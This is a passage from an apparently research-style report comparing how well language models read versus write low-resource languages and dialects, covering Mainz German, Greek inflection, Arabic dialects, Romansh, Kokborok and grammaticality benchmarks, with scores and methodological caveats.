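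Llama-3.3-70B defined the most words correctly, at 116 (6.27%). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was best at supplying the word, with 28 correct (1.51%). The averages over all the models were 4.24% for definitions and 0.56% for supplying the word.

Llama-3.3-70B also graded the definitions by deciding whether each meant the same as the dictionary's. This requires no knowledge of the dialect, since both definitions are in standard German. Bui and colleagues checked 50 of the definitions it accepted and agreed with 46, so the best score is probably closer to 5.8%. The definitions Llama graded included its own, which may have helped it rank first.

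The same models took both tests with an English dictionary, averaging 87% for giving definitions and 59% for supplying words. They know English vocabulary well, so most of that 28-point difference must come from the task. A definition can use any wording and match any of a word's listed meanings, whereas the word has to match the dictionary's exactly, even if the definition fits several words. If the task lowered scores by the same proportion in the dialect, the average for supplying words would be about 2.9%. The actual average was only 0.56%, so the models probably do write the dialect worse than they understand it. Spelling may explain some of the remaining difference. Speakers call the dialect both *Meenzerisch* and *Määnzerisch*, and a model got no credit for a spelling that differed from the dictionary's.

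Bui and colleagues then tried to help Llama-3.3-70B. When they added 50 dictionary entries with similar spellings to the prompt, its accuracy on definitions rose from 6.27% to 9.24%. Ten random entries raised it to 7.67%, a gain that could be due to chance. They also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, work out rules from 250 entries, such as that *aa* in the dialect often corresponds to *ei* in standard German. With these rules, Llama reached 8.37%.

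Neither method helped much with writing. Accuracy was 1.03% without them, 1.24% with five random examples and 0.76% with the rules, and both changes are small enough to be chance. One likely reason is that the rules convert dialect into standard German, which is what a reader needs. To write, a model has to think of the right standard German word and then apply the rule backwards, which often leaves several possible spellings. Some dialect words, such as the Mainz word *Schimmes* (standard German *Hunger*, "hunger"), also have no similar word in standard German, so no spelling rule can produce them.

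### Choosing and writing Greek word forms

Greek has far more data than Mossi or the Mainz dialect. It has a standard spelling and a large modern literature, and several groups have built language models specially for it. *MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) is still useful here because its recognition test is closer to judging than translation is. It tests inflection, the way a word changes for case, number, person or tense, with 500 items checked by a native-speaking linguist. The items mostly use less common words, so that models cannot rely on forms they have memorised.

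Each item comes in two versions. In the recognition version, the model gets four very similar candidates, and the one it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, is taken as its answer. In the production version, it must write the answer with the exact accents. Half of the items require a single form and half a whole set, such as all six persons of a verb in one tense. Under the strict scoring, an item counts only if every form is right.

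With four options instead of two, the correction for guessing becomes (4 × score − 1)/3. The table applies it to the recognition scores.

| Model | Recognition | Recognition, corrected | Writing, per form | Writing, every form right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophea-Genesis-1 (27B) | 91% | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Sophea-Titan-1 (27B) | 84% | 79% | 80% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82% | 76% | 72% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% | 52% | 69% | 53% |
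| Qwen3-32B | 77% | 70% | 52% | 35% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 84% | 78% | 39% | 36% |
| Krikri-8B | 82% | 75% | 31% | 30% |
| Meltemi-7B | 77% | 69% | 9% | 14% |

Before the correction, every model scored higher on recognition than on strictly scored writing, by 7 to 63 points. The correction removes Gemma 4's 11-point gap and cuts Sophea-Genesis-1's to 4 points. Strict scoring accounts for some of the remaining gaps, because a verb item gives a model one choice in the recognition test but six chances to make a mistake in the writing test. When scores are counted per form, Sophea-Titan-1's gap also disappears and Qwen3.6's falls to 4 points.

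By either measure, four models still recognised far more than they wrote. The gap, counted per form after the correction, is 18 points for Qwen3-32B, 40 for EuroLLM, 45 for Krikri and 60 for Meltemi. Krikri and Meltemi are small models built for Greek, and Krikri recognised correct forms about as well as Qwen3.6, which has more than three times as many parameters. This looks like the pattern the report's question assumes, where a model recognises a correct form but cannot produce it.

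Meltemi's gap is probably exaggerated, though, because some of its answers may have failed over their formatting. It scored 35% on an English test of following formatting instructions, while the other models scored at least 71%.

Gaps of this kind also need to be compared with those in a language the models know well. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a set of questions about African cultures, every model scored much lower on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, even in English. Perros and colleagues make no such comparison.

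Items that ask for a single form make the fairest comparison, since the recognition and writing versions each need only one answer. Perros and colleagues report these items separately only for their own model, Sophea-Genesis-1. On the 250 single-form items it recognised 90% (87% after the correction) and wrote 89%, so it had no gap. On nouns it chose the right form 80% of the time and wrote it 88% of the time. A model that can write a form should be able to recognise it, so the recognition test probably understates what models know. The recognition test ran without the chat format that models learn in post-training, while the writing test used it.

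Sophea-Genesis-1 is a further-trained version of Qwen3.6-27B. Perros and colleagues kept the test words out of its inflection training. With the further training, the share of items the model wrote perfectly rose from 63% to 84%, while recognition rose from 82% to 91%. They have not published the training recipe, but the result suggests that the gap between writing and recognition depends on what a model has been trained to do and is not a fixed property of language models.

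Choosing among four forms is also easier than judging a text, because the right answer is always there and the model can compare it with the others. A judge sees one form and has to accept or reject it. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this in Turkish and Finnish, which build long words out of many small parts, by asking models whether a given combination of parts was a valid word. The models did much better than chance on individual combinations, but not consistently.

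### From words to sentences

Chang and Bafna's scoring ignores word order and accepts most wrong endings, so a model could get full marks for a sentence that no speaker would write. But the scores do predict which languages a model translates better. Single-word scores correlated with BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference, at 0.87 for translation into English and 0.77 for translation from English. Chang and Bafna could check this only in languages for which they had parallel sentences, at most 212, and the other 2,500 or so have even less data.

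Tests on single words can also understate what a model understands, because they lack the clues a sentence gives. Aya-101 correctly translated 5% of words from Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, when it saw them alone, and 30% when it saw them in a sentence. From English into Sango, context made almost no difference (0.9% against 1.6%). The words tested alone and in sentences were not the same, and those in sentences are probably more common, so the true effect of context on reading may be smaller.

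Dialect dictionaries have a similar bias, since they concentrate on words that differ from the standard language. Bui and colleagues quote a native speaker who defends the dialect with the words "Kuldur ist wischtisch", which anyone who knows the standard German "Kultur ist wichtig" ("culture is important") can read. So a model that defines only 6% of the dictionary's words could still follow much of a carnival speech.

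These tests don't measure whether a document is coherent, keeps to one style or sounds natural, but they are relevant to labelling because weak word knowledge limits some tasks much more than others. Suppose a news story contains ten words that each indicate its topic, and a model has a 20% chance of knowing each one. If those chances are independent, the model has an 89% chance of knowing at least one, which may be enough to label the story as sport. But if the task is to notice a single verb with the wrong ending, the model has to know that verb, unless a general rule reveals the mistake, so its chance is about 20%.

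## Translating out of a language and into it

A model translating Romansh into German has to understand the Romansh and then write German, which models do well. A model translating the other way has to read German, which is easy for it, and write Romansh. Chang and Bafna therefore used the first direction to test understanding and the second to test writing, though mostly with single words. Full translation also tests endings, word order and choice of dialect, so it comes closer to what a reader would call writing the language. However, the two scores come from texts in different languages, so a gap between them may partly reflect a difference between the languages.

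### Eight Arabic dialects

Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic later, mostly for formal use. Some dialects differ as much as Spanish and Romanian do. In *AL-QASIDA*, Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on the dialects of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco. The models were GPT-4o, two models built for Arabic, and three open models (Command-R, Command-R+ and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1), each with and without post-training.

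Robinson and colleagues tested four abilities. Fidelity is replying in the dialect that the user writes in or asks for. They measured understanding by translation from the dialect into English and by whether replies followed requests in dialect. They measured quality by translation from English into the dialect and by the fluency of the result. Diglossia is translating between a dialect and standard Arabic.

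To score fidelity, they multiplied the outputs of two classifiers:

ADI2 = how dialectal the text is × probability that it comes from the right country

A reply that gets 0.6 for dialectness and 0.5 for Egypt scores 0.3. Many sentences are equally good in Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The second classifier may split its probability among neighbouring countries like these, so even a native speaker's sentence can score well below 1. Robinson and colleagues therefore also report a version of the score that accepts any dialect from the right region.

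Almost all the models scored below 0.5 when the prompt was in dialect. When an English prompt asked for a reply in a particular dialect, GPT-4o was the only model to score above 0.13, and it did so for only four of the eight dialects. Most of the failures were replies in standard Arabic. The models scored higher when translating from the dialects into English than from English into the dialects. They did worst at translating between dialect and standard Arabic. The two share so much vocabulary that an untranslated sentence matches the reference fairly well, and the models often scored below that or barely above it. A model that can't tell Egyptian forms from standard Arabic ones would also be a poor judge of whether a text is good Egyptian.

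Two native speakers of Egyptian and one of Syrian Arabic then rated outputs from Command-R+ and GPT-4o, 50 prompts per model. They found that the replies followed the requests, the translations kept the meaning, and the Arabic was fluent, but most of it was in the wrong variety. This is better evidence than the translation scores because a single reply shows both that the model understood the dialect and that it didn't write in it.

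### Unwilling or unable

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can write the dialects but tend not to. In one conversation, a researcher asked GPT-4o, in Egyptian Arabic, to speak that dialect. The reply began with the Egyptian equivalent of "sure, no problem" and then switched to standard Arabic. It took 14 turns to get a satisfactory answer.

Two other pieces of evidence are stronger. First, the base versions of Command-R and Command-R+ kept to the user's dialect better than the post-trained versions, which suggests that post-training had taught the models to prefer standard Arabic. The effect isn't universal, since Llama 3.1 did about as well with post-training as without it, and the base version of Command-R+ wrote badly and often ignored the request. Second, adding five example exchanges to the prompt raised Command-R+'s scores in every comparison. Five examples are too few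 to teach a dialect, so the model must already have known some of it.

The claim that the models write dialect fluently is less well supported. Raters gave the top fluency mark to text that could pass as native Arabic, including perfect replies in standard Arabic. Robinson and colleagues found no significant decline in fluency as replies became more dialectal, but with 50 prompts per model and few replies in real dialect, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

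Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, tried stronger ways to get two Arabic models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, to write dialect. Explicitly prompting ALLaM for the dialect raised its ADI2 score from 0.31 to 0.63 for Egyptian and from 0.17 to 0.52 for Moroccan, but only from 0.04 to 0.19 for Saudi. They also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. They averaged the difference between the activations for dialect sentences and for the same sentences in standard Arabic, then added that average to the model's activations while it wrote its first 30 tokens. This produced some dialect even when the prompt was in standard Arabic.

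Eight annotators, two per dialect, rated the results without knowing which model or method had produced them. Steering made the dialect more authentic for both models in all four dialects. But Fanar's Moroccan became less fluent and less coherent, and the annotators' average rating for it fell from 3.0 to 2.7 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same three qualities, and its average for Fanar's Moroccan rose from 2.9 to 4.1. So reluctance seems to explain a good deal in Egyptian, while in Moroccan Fanar also had limited ability.

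### Six kinds of Romansh

Between 40,000 and 60,000 people in the Swiss canton of Grisons speak Romansh. It has five regional written varieties, which are often mutually unintelligible. Linguists constructed a sixth, Rumantsch Grischun, for official use, and most of the Romansh on the web is written in it. Vamvas and colleagues tested translation between German and all six varieties. The table gives average BLEU scores for three Gemini models and for a system they trained starting from NLLB, an open translation model from Meta.

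| System | Into Romansh | Out of Romansh | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6 | 49.3 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7 | 50.8 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 28.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuned NLLB | 42.5 | 46.3 | 3.8 |

The gap between translating out of a language and into it is widest in the smallest varieties. About 3% of Romansh speakers speak Sutsilvan. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.7 translating out of Sutsilvan and 55.8 out of Rumantsch Grischun, a modest difference. It scored 17.3 translating into Sutsilvan and 45.3 into Rumantsch Grischun.

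As with Arabic, the models drift towards the variety with more text. When Vamvas and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate into Sutsilvan, its output matched the Rumantsch Grischun reference (22.0) better than the Sutsilvan one (10.6). Gemini 3.7 Flash's output was also closer to the Rumantsch Grischun reference, but only slightly (16.3 against 14.8). A Sutsilvan dictionary contained 88.5% of the words in real Sutsilvan text but less than 59% of the words in Gemini 2.5 Flash's output.

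Reluctance is a less convincing explanation here. The prompts named the variety, and adding examples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score for translation into Romansh only from 20.4 to 23.6 on the development half of the test. The model probably knows too little Sutsilvan to write it.

### From Kokborok to 1,600 languages

Kokborok, a Tibeto-Burman language with about 1.5 million speakers, is an official language of the Indian state of Tripura. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok*, Nyalang and Debbarma (2026) trained a smaller version of NLLB on about 36,000 sentence pairs in both directions. It scored 38.56 BLEU into English and 15.25 into Kokborok on general text, and 28.03 and 17.30 on Bible text. NLLB is a dedicated translation model, so the gap between the two directions isn't limited to chatbots.

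*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) compared many more languages. The team, at Meta, built translation systems for about 1,600 languages and tested them against general-purpose models. The table gives chrF++ scores on one of their benchmarks for Google's Gemma 3, a general-purpose model with 27 billion parameters, and for Meta's 8-billion-parameter translation model. chrF++ measures how closely a translation matches a reference in short sequences of characters and words. The resource levels are Meta's own.

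| Resource level | Gemma 3, into English | Gemma 3, from English | Gap | Meta, into English | Meta, from English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65.3 | 62.6 | 2.7 | 65.1 | 60.7 | 4.4 |
| Mid | 51.3 | 40.9 | 10.4 | 53.5 | 45.8 | 7.7 |
| Low | 34.8 | 24.0 | 10.8 | 38.7 | 30.8 | 7.9 |
| Very low | 27.4 | 14.8 | 12.6 | 27.6 | 18.8 | 8.8 |
| Zero | 24.6 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 21.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 |

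Both gaps widen as resources shrink, but understanding also gets much worse. Alastruey and colleagues say their models are close to solving the "understanding" part of translation for the 1,600 languages, which seems generous. They estimated how many of 1,560 languages their models translate into English well enough to convey the core meaning of most sentences, using Bible text and an automatic metric calibrated on human ratings. The better of their two models reached that level in 440 languages, about twice as many as the older NLLB's 221 but only 28% of those tested.

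Some large tests can't measure the gap between the two directions. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on Bible verses in 43 Ghanaian languages paired with English, but does not report each direction separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average BLEU, 24.6. Siwu, a small language, scored higher than Twi, Ghana's best-resourced language. Moore and colleagues attribute this partly to the quality of the Bible translations. Some of those translations may also have been in the models' training data.

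Burkert and colleagues scored newer models, but only on round-trip translation from English and back. On the harder items in Fijian, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.36 and 0.41 depending on its settings, against 0.62 for the later Claude Fable 5 and 0.65 for GPT-5.5. In Maltese, every leading model scored at least 0.84. The newer models have clearly improved where the older ones were weakest. However, a low score could come from errors in either direction, and a high score doesn't guarantee good Fijian, since a model can sometimes recover its own meaning from a text that no Fijian speaker would accept.

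### Comparing scores in two languages

BLEU gives credit only for exact word matches, which lowers scores more in some languages than in others. Kokborok marks tense with suffixes, so a translator who chooses a slightly different form gets no credit for the word. On general text, Nyalang and Debbarma report a BLEU score 23 points higher for translation into English than into Kokborok. The gap is 6 points in chrF, which gives credit for partly matching words (53.9 into English, 47.7 into Kokborok). On Bible text, the chrF gap is 1 point.

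A low BLEU score for translation into a language doesn't have to mean bad writing either. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, had speakers rate translations from English by three commercial models. The models' BLEU scores into Hausa were only 13.5 to 15.8, yet the raters gave their translations 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 overall. Translations into Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2.3 million speakers, got 1.0 to 2.2. Poor references are part of the problem. Adjovi and colleagues checked 50 of the web-collected reference pairs and gave them an average of 2.94 out of 5, and one supposedly Fongbe reference was in Chinese.

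Useless translations also score higher into English than out of it, as Gemma 2B's results in Mossi suggested. Before any training on Kokborok, NLLB could hardly translate a word, with BLEU below 1 in both directions, but its chrF was 17.1 into English and 11.9 into Kokborok. If the difference is similar for other languages, it could account for about a third of Gemma 3's 13-point gap in the lowest group of languages. Gemma 3's score from English in that group was 11.6, about the same as NLLB's score into Kokborok before training on it.

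Metrics that use a trained model to predict human ratings don't solve the problem. COMET, the best known of these, scored Nyalang and Debbarma's system about equally in both directions (0.693 and 0.696). But COMET depends on a language model that may never have seen the language being tested. That model wasn't trained on Fongbe, and COMET ranked Qwen2.5-7B first of four systems in that language, even though Qwen's BLEU score was 0.53 and Adjovi and colleagues thought its translations too poor to be worth showing to human raters.

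Several comparisons avoid parts of the objection. Alastruey and colleagues paired each language with a larger neighbour other than English, such as Spanish for Basque. For Gemma 3, the gap between translating out of a language and into it was 10.5 points with English and 7.0 with the neighbours. So part of the gap comes from how well models write English, or from metrics that score English generously, but two-thirds of it remained. They also found that their own model translated into a language about equally well whether or not the source was English, but often translated out of a language less well when the target wasn't English. This fits the idea that writing is the main difficulty.

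The Romansh test uses the same source texts for all six varieties, so translations from any of them into German are scored against the same references. Gemini 3 Pro's scores for translating from the smallest variety and from the best-resourced one, which are only 7 points apart, are therefore directly comparable.

The comparison between Gemini and the fine-tuned system gives even better evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash beats the fine-tuned system by about 4 BLEU points when translating out of Romansh but loses by nearly 14 when translating into it. Both systems are scored against the same references in each direction, so a quirk of BLEU in Romansh can't explain the reversal. It is also possible to score well in Romansh, since the fine-tuned system gets within 4 points of its own German score. The comparison doesn't measure Gemini's reading and writing on a single scale, but it does show that Gemini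 writes Romansh far worse than its understanding of the language would suggest.

Native speakers confirmed the half of this that concerns translation into Romansh. Seventeen of them rated translations into all six varieties without knowing which system had produced them, and found the fine-tuned system's Romansh much more fluent than Gemini 3 Pro's. The raters agreed fairly well on fluency (a correlation of 0.68 on single passages) and much less on accuracy (0.32). Like the raters for Kokborok, Hausa and Fongbe, they scored only translations into the language. The closest thing to a matching human check on understanding is the Arabic raters' finding that replies in the wrong dialect still did what the user had asked.

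Training can also create or remove a gap between the two directions. Luo, Xu and colleagues found in *NiuTrans.LMT* that fine-tuning on many languages at once can make translation into English substantially worse. They blame the shortcut of reusing the same data for both directions, which makes one English sentence the correct output for source sentences in many languages. Since a gap can shrink because translation into English got worse, a small gap is a good sign only if both scores are high.

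### Making training data from real text

A translation system learns from pairs of matching sentences, and low-resource languages have few of them. A language model can create more pairs by translating German text into Romansh or real Romansh text into German. Researchers usually call the second method back-translation when the goal is a system that writes Romansh. This method uses the model only to translate out of Romansh, which it does well.

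Vamvas and colleagues compared translating out of Romansh with translating into it. They gathered 140 million tokens of real Romansh from newspapers, schoolbooks, websites and other sources, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate it all into German for about $315. They also had the same model translate a similar amount of German news and web text into the Romansh varieties. They then trained one version of NLLB on each set plus existing human translations, and a third on the human translations alone.

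| Synthetic training data | Into Romansh (BLEU) | Into Sutsilvan (BLEU) | Out of Romansh (BLEU) | Out of Romansh (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 29.2 | 33.9 | 82.0 |
| German translated into Romansh | 26.6 | 12.1 | 46.6 | 91.4 |
| Romansh translated into German | 42.5 | 40.6 | 46.3 | 92.4 |

Training on Romansh written by Gemini made the system worse at writing Romansh than training without synthetic data, and badly damaged its Sutsilvan. The system had learned to imitate Gemini, which writes Rumantsch Grischun when asked for Sutsilvan. It also acquired a 20-point gap between translating into and out of Romansh, close to Gemini's own. When the training data instead paired real Romansh with Gemini's German translations, any mistakes were in the German, where Gemini makes few, and the system outscored Gemini 3 Pro by 23 points in Sutsilvan.

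Translation out of Romansh improved greatly with either method, presumably because a system can learn to understand Romansh from imperfect examples, as long as the German it is trained to produce is good. The Kokborok results are similar. Nyalang and Debbarma had Gemini translate 25,000 English sentences into Kokborok for about $7. Adding these to the training data raised BLEU on general text by 5.7 points for translation out of Kokborok and by 1.9 points for translation into it. They did not try translating real Kokborok into English, so we don't know how much better that would have been.

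Checking such data automatically is hard. Nyalang and Debbarma tried to filter out bad pairs with a multilingual model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, but the model had never been trained on Kokborok. A typical cut-off of 0.5 would have removed 80% of the pairs, although they found acceptable translations at every level of similarity when they read pairs themselves.

Back-translation needs a supply of real text and a model that can read it. Romansh has few speakers, but it has newspapers, a public broadcaster and close relatives among the Romance languages. Translating Mossi into English with models that recognise one word in twenty would produce fluent English with little connection to the Mossi. The Romansh experiment also suggests how to label text in a language that a model reads well. Having the model label real Sutsilvan sentences should be safer than having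 it write new ones to fit a label, though Vamvas and colleagues tested only translation.

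## Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones

Anyone who grades Romansh or Wolof prose has to notice wrong forms, a skill that translation tests don't measure. Linguists test it with minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in a single form and only one is correct.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six families of open models on 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages. The pairs come from the MultiBLiMP benchmark, whose developers generated them automatically by taking a correct sentence and swapping one verb or participle for a form that disagrees with its subject in number, person or gender.

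### One pair, tested four ways

One of the English pairs begins "Many details remain to be worked out", and its faulty twin has "remains" instead. A language model gives every sentence a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The two sentences share their first two words, so most of the difference comes from how likely the model finds "remain" and "remains" after "Many details". Researchers usually take logarithms and compute

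margin = log P(correct sentence) − log P(faulty sentence)

A margin of 5 means the model gives the correct sentence about 150 times the probability of the faulty one (e to the power of 5). The model passes the pair if the margin is above zero, however small. It would pass half of all pairs by guessing.

Chen and Jumelet ran this comparison in three ways. They gave the model each sentence alone, after the cue "The following is a sentence in English" (with the right language named), or after a translation of that cue into the language they were testing. In a fourth test, they showed the model both sentences and asked it to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was grammatically correct. Only this fourth test resembles how people use a model as a judge. They ran all four tests on each model's base version, which has only been pretrained, and on its post-trained version, which has also learned to follow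 instructions.

### Results by amount of data

The table sorts the languages by their number of tokens in a large web corpus. The scores are averages over the largest model in each family, and these models have 3 to 35 billion parameters. The last column follows from the gaps that Chen and Jumelet report between the two kinds of test.

| Tokens on the web | Languages | Examples | Base model, by probability | Post-trained, by probability | Post-trained, when asked |
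|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | English, Russian | 97.9% | 94.5% | 85.2% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | Turkish, Icelandic | 93.9% | 89.9% | 80.6% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Welsh, Northern Sami | 83.2% | 79.0% | 67.3% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | Wolof, Gothic | 65.3% | 62.5% | 56.2% |

Base models average 97.85% accuracy in the best-resourced tier of languages and 65.31% in the lowest. Corrected for guessing (twice the score, minus 1), these scores mean the models can identify the right form in about 96 of 100 pairs in the top tier and 31 in the bottom tier.

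The second tier contains languages that other studies treat as low-resource. Icelandic makes up 0.038% of a 2026 web crawl, which counts as low-resource under the cut-offs of Lai and colleagues, yet the largest Gemma 3 model (27 billion parameters) passed 95.7% of the Icelandic pairs. Kazakh and Basque are in the same tier, and Gemma 3 scored 96% on both. For languages with this much text, a good base model's probabilities are a reliable guide to grammatical agreement.

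The bottom tier includes Gothic, Hittite and other dead languages, and some of its test sets are tiny, such as the nine pairs for Tupinambá, a language of Brazil. Chen and Jumelet give each language equal weight, so these small sets pull the average down. When they kept only the 12 languages with the most pairs, Gemma 3's average score rose from 66.7% to 72.0%. Scores also vary widely between languages. Gemma 3 passed 84.5% of the pairs in Wolof, which has millions of speakers in Senegal, but only 51.7% in Erzya, a Uralic language of Russia, which is no better than guessing.

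*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), the benchmark's paper, reports results for Goldfish models, which are very small and each trained on text in only one language. They scored 97.0% in Wolof and 96.9% in Northern Sami, where Gemma 3 scored 84.5% and 74.1%. The low scores therefore don't come from faulty or impossible test pairs. Even the little text available in these languages is enough to learn agreement, but the large multilingual models have not learned it as well, perhaps because that text is too small a share of their training data to have much effect.

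### What post-training costs

Post-trained models did worse than base models in all four tiers. The largest Gemma 3 model fell from 99.2% to 96.2% in English and from 92.2% to 84.3% in Hebrew. Chen and Jumelet call this loss the linguistic alignment tax, and divide it by the base model's lead over guessing so that they can compare languages:

cost of post-training = (base accuracy − post-trained accuracy) / (base accuracy − 50%)

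This is 3.0 / 49.2, or 6%, in English and 7.9 / 42.2, or 19%, in Hebrew. Correcting both scores for guessing and then calculating the share of the model's knowledge that was lost gives the same result.

For the largest Gemma 3 model, the proportional loss rises from 7% in the top tier to 21% in the bottom one, though the bottom estimate is uncertain and overlaps with that of the tier above. The loss does not rise this way when measured in percentage points. Averaged over the six families, it is between 2.8 and 4.2 points in every tier, and smallest in the bottom one, where models score too close to guessing to lose much.

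The drop also varies a lot between families, from 1.4% for TinyAya, a small multilingual model from Cohere, to 30.9% for Gemma 4. Size can't explain this, since TinyAya is the smallest of the six. Chen and Jumelet can't identify the cause because none of the developers have published how they post-trained their models.

In their comparison of individual pairs, Gemma 4's post-training turned 14.5% of all pairs from right to wrong and only 2.9% from wrong to right. The base model mostly had small margins on the pairs that were lost (a median of 5.0, against 8.0 for those that were kept). But margins don't explain the whole difference between languages. In every family, the odds of losing a pair were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the bottom tier as in the top tier at the same margin.

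On the "Many details remain" pair, the base version of Gemma 4 correctly preferred "remain", but the post-trained version preferred "remains". A model that writes good English probably still has the knowledge of how English verbs agree, so the test format is a likelier explanation. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on bare text but put the sentences for post-trained models into a chat format, where a lone sentence with no request is an unusual message. The measured decline therefore combines the effect of post-training on the model's knowledge with the effect of the chat format on its probabilities. Either effect would loosen the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved, which depends on well-calibrated probabilities.

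### Probabilities against answers

The second measure compares two scores for the same post-trained model:

gap = accuracy by probability − accuracy when asked

Llama 3 8B gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 79.2% of the pairs, but picked it only 57.3% of the time when asked to choose. The model seems to have information about grammar that it doesn't use when answering. Chen and Jumelet call this difference the inarticulate gap, and earlier work had found it in English.

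They conclude that the gap appears mainly in well-resourced languages, because in other languages the probabilities are so close to guessing that the models have little knowledge that could go undetected. Their clearest evidence comes from the smallest Gemma 3 model, whose gap was 23 points in the top tier and 3.5 in the bottom. The contrast is weaker among the largest models, whose gaps averaged 9.3 points in the top tier, 11.7 in the third and 6.3 in the bottom.

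The order of the tiers reverses if we divide the gap by the lead over guessing, as Chen and Jumelet do for the loss from post-training. When asked, the large models lose about a fifth of their above-chance accuracy in the top tier and about half in the bottom tier. This relative loss matters more to someone who wants to use a model as a judge. The bottom-tier score of 56.2% is what a model would get by judging 12 pairs in 100 correctly and guessing on the rest, compared with 25 in 100 by probability. These proportions are rough because both figures are low and the averages behind them include the tiny test sets.

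Gemma 4 is the exception, because it did better when asked (82.3%) than by probability (76.1%). It is also the family whose accuracy post-training lowered the most, and its base version scored 85.6% by probability. Asking the chat model therefore recovered most of the base model's accuracy, while using its probabilities in the chat format did not. The gap between the two methods was only 2 points for Qwen 3.5, another recent family, and was widest for Llama 3 and TinyAya. This suggests that the gap depends largely on how well a model follows instructions, which is improving.

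Comparing probabilities is not always more accurate than asking the model. Burkert and colleagues mention a small Mandarin experiment by Hu and Levy in which comparing probabilities got about 60% of pairs right and asking got about 80%, the reverse of the usual result in English.

Adding a cue in the language of the test raised the post-trained models' average by 2.3 points over the sentences alone. The gain was close to zero in well-resourced languages and about 2.8 points in the bottom tier, once Chen and Jumelet left out languages such as Gothic for which they had no full translation of the cue. They take this as evidence that the models have knowledge that only shows up with the right prompt. But a cue in English raised the average by 1.8 points, so most of the benefit may come from naming the language. Gemma 4 did better with the English cue than with the translated one. Naming the language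 or adding a sentence in it is easy, but the gain is too small to make a model that judges sentences poorly judge them well.

### What agreement leaves out

Chen and Jumelet tested only agreement, and they switched reasoning off in models that have it. Agreement is probably one of the easier parts of grammar for a language model, because nearly every sentence contains an example. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes MultiBLiMP as fairly simple, and notes that Goldfish models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8% on it across European languages.

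*BLiMPPI* (2026) tests a rarer pattern, polarity items, which are words like "ever" that fit in "nobody has ever left" but not in "somebody has ever left". Six models averaged 66.7% on these items in Icelandic, compared with 86.4% on agreement. In Armenian, they averaged 73.4% on polarity items and 91.8% on agreement. The Icelandic polarity score is based on only 47 sentence pairs, and results varied widely between models. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma got 94% right, while EuroLLM, a European model with 9 billion parameters, got 6%, so it preferred the faulty sentence almost every time. A model that scores well on agreement in a language may therefore still judge other parts of its grammar poorly.

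### One sentence at a time

The yes-or-no test in M-GATE, a benchmark by Burkert and colleagues, is closer to real judging because the model sees one sentence, with no corrected version, and must say whether it has any grammar or spelling issues.

Three linguists per language wrote the sentences and tested each one on five mid-range models, keeping it only if at least two models misjudged it. The other two linguists for that language then checked it, which removed about one sentence in six. The final set contains the hardest of the remaining sentences. One faulty Fijian sentence about eating fish uses the verb *kana*, "eat", where the object requires the form *kania*. A Czech one puts the object of "avoid" in the wrong case, through confusion with a verb that means nearly the same thing. Neither error would be visible in an English translation.

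Of the 53 models, 29 did no better than chance even at their best settings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest Matthews correlation, 0.36, which corresponds to about 68% correct answers. On average, the models flagged 44% of the ungrammatical sentences and accepted 54% of the grammatical ones, so they leaned towards accepting text. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led mainly because they caught more of the ungrammatical sentences (78% and 72%), but they also wrongly flagged about 40% of the grammatical ones.

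GPT-5.5 had the best score for translating English sentences into Finnish and back, 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scored only 0.18 for judging grammar. The model therefore seems better at writing Finnish than at judging it, the opposite of the gap this report is about. Burkert and colleagues think models accept many errors because native speakers also make them, so the training text contains many of them. A model can then write as native speakers do without knowing what counts as an error in the standard language.

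Most of the reversal, though, comes from the linguists selecting sentences that fooled models, which we should expect to produce scores near chance. Burkert and colleagues also tested the models on sentences by the same linguists that had passed the checks without this selection. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.18 to 0.90, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.36 to 0.94. If half of those sentences were faulty, 0.94 means about 97% correct. Current models therefore detect ordinary errors well, at least in the languages sampled, but they miss a certain kind of error that a careful native speaker would catch. The grammar and translation scores are also on different scales, so the difference between them doesn't measure a gap.

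M-GATE can't show how grammar judgement changes with the amount of data, because it tests each language on different sentences, and the results depend more on the sentences than on the languages. Nearly all the models scored at or below chance in Polish and Japanese, two of the best-resourced languages in the set, as well as in Khmer, Tagalog and Fijian. Most of them beat chance in Kinyarwanda and Nepali.

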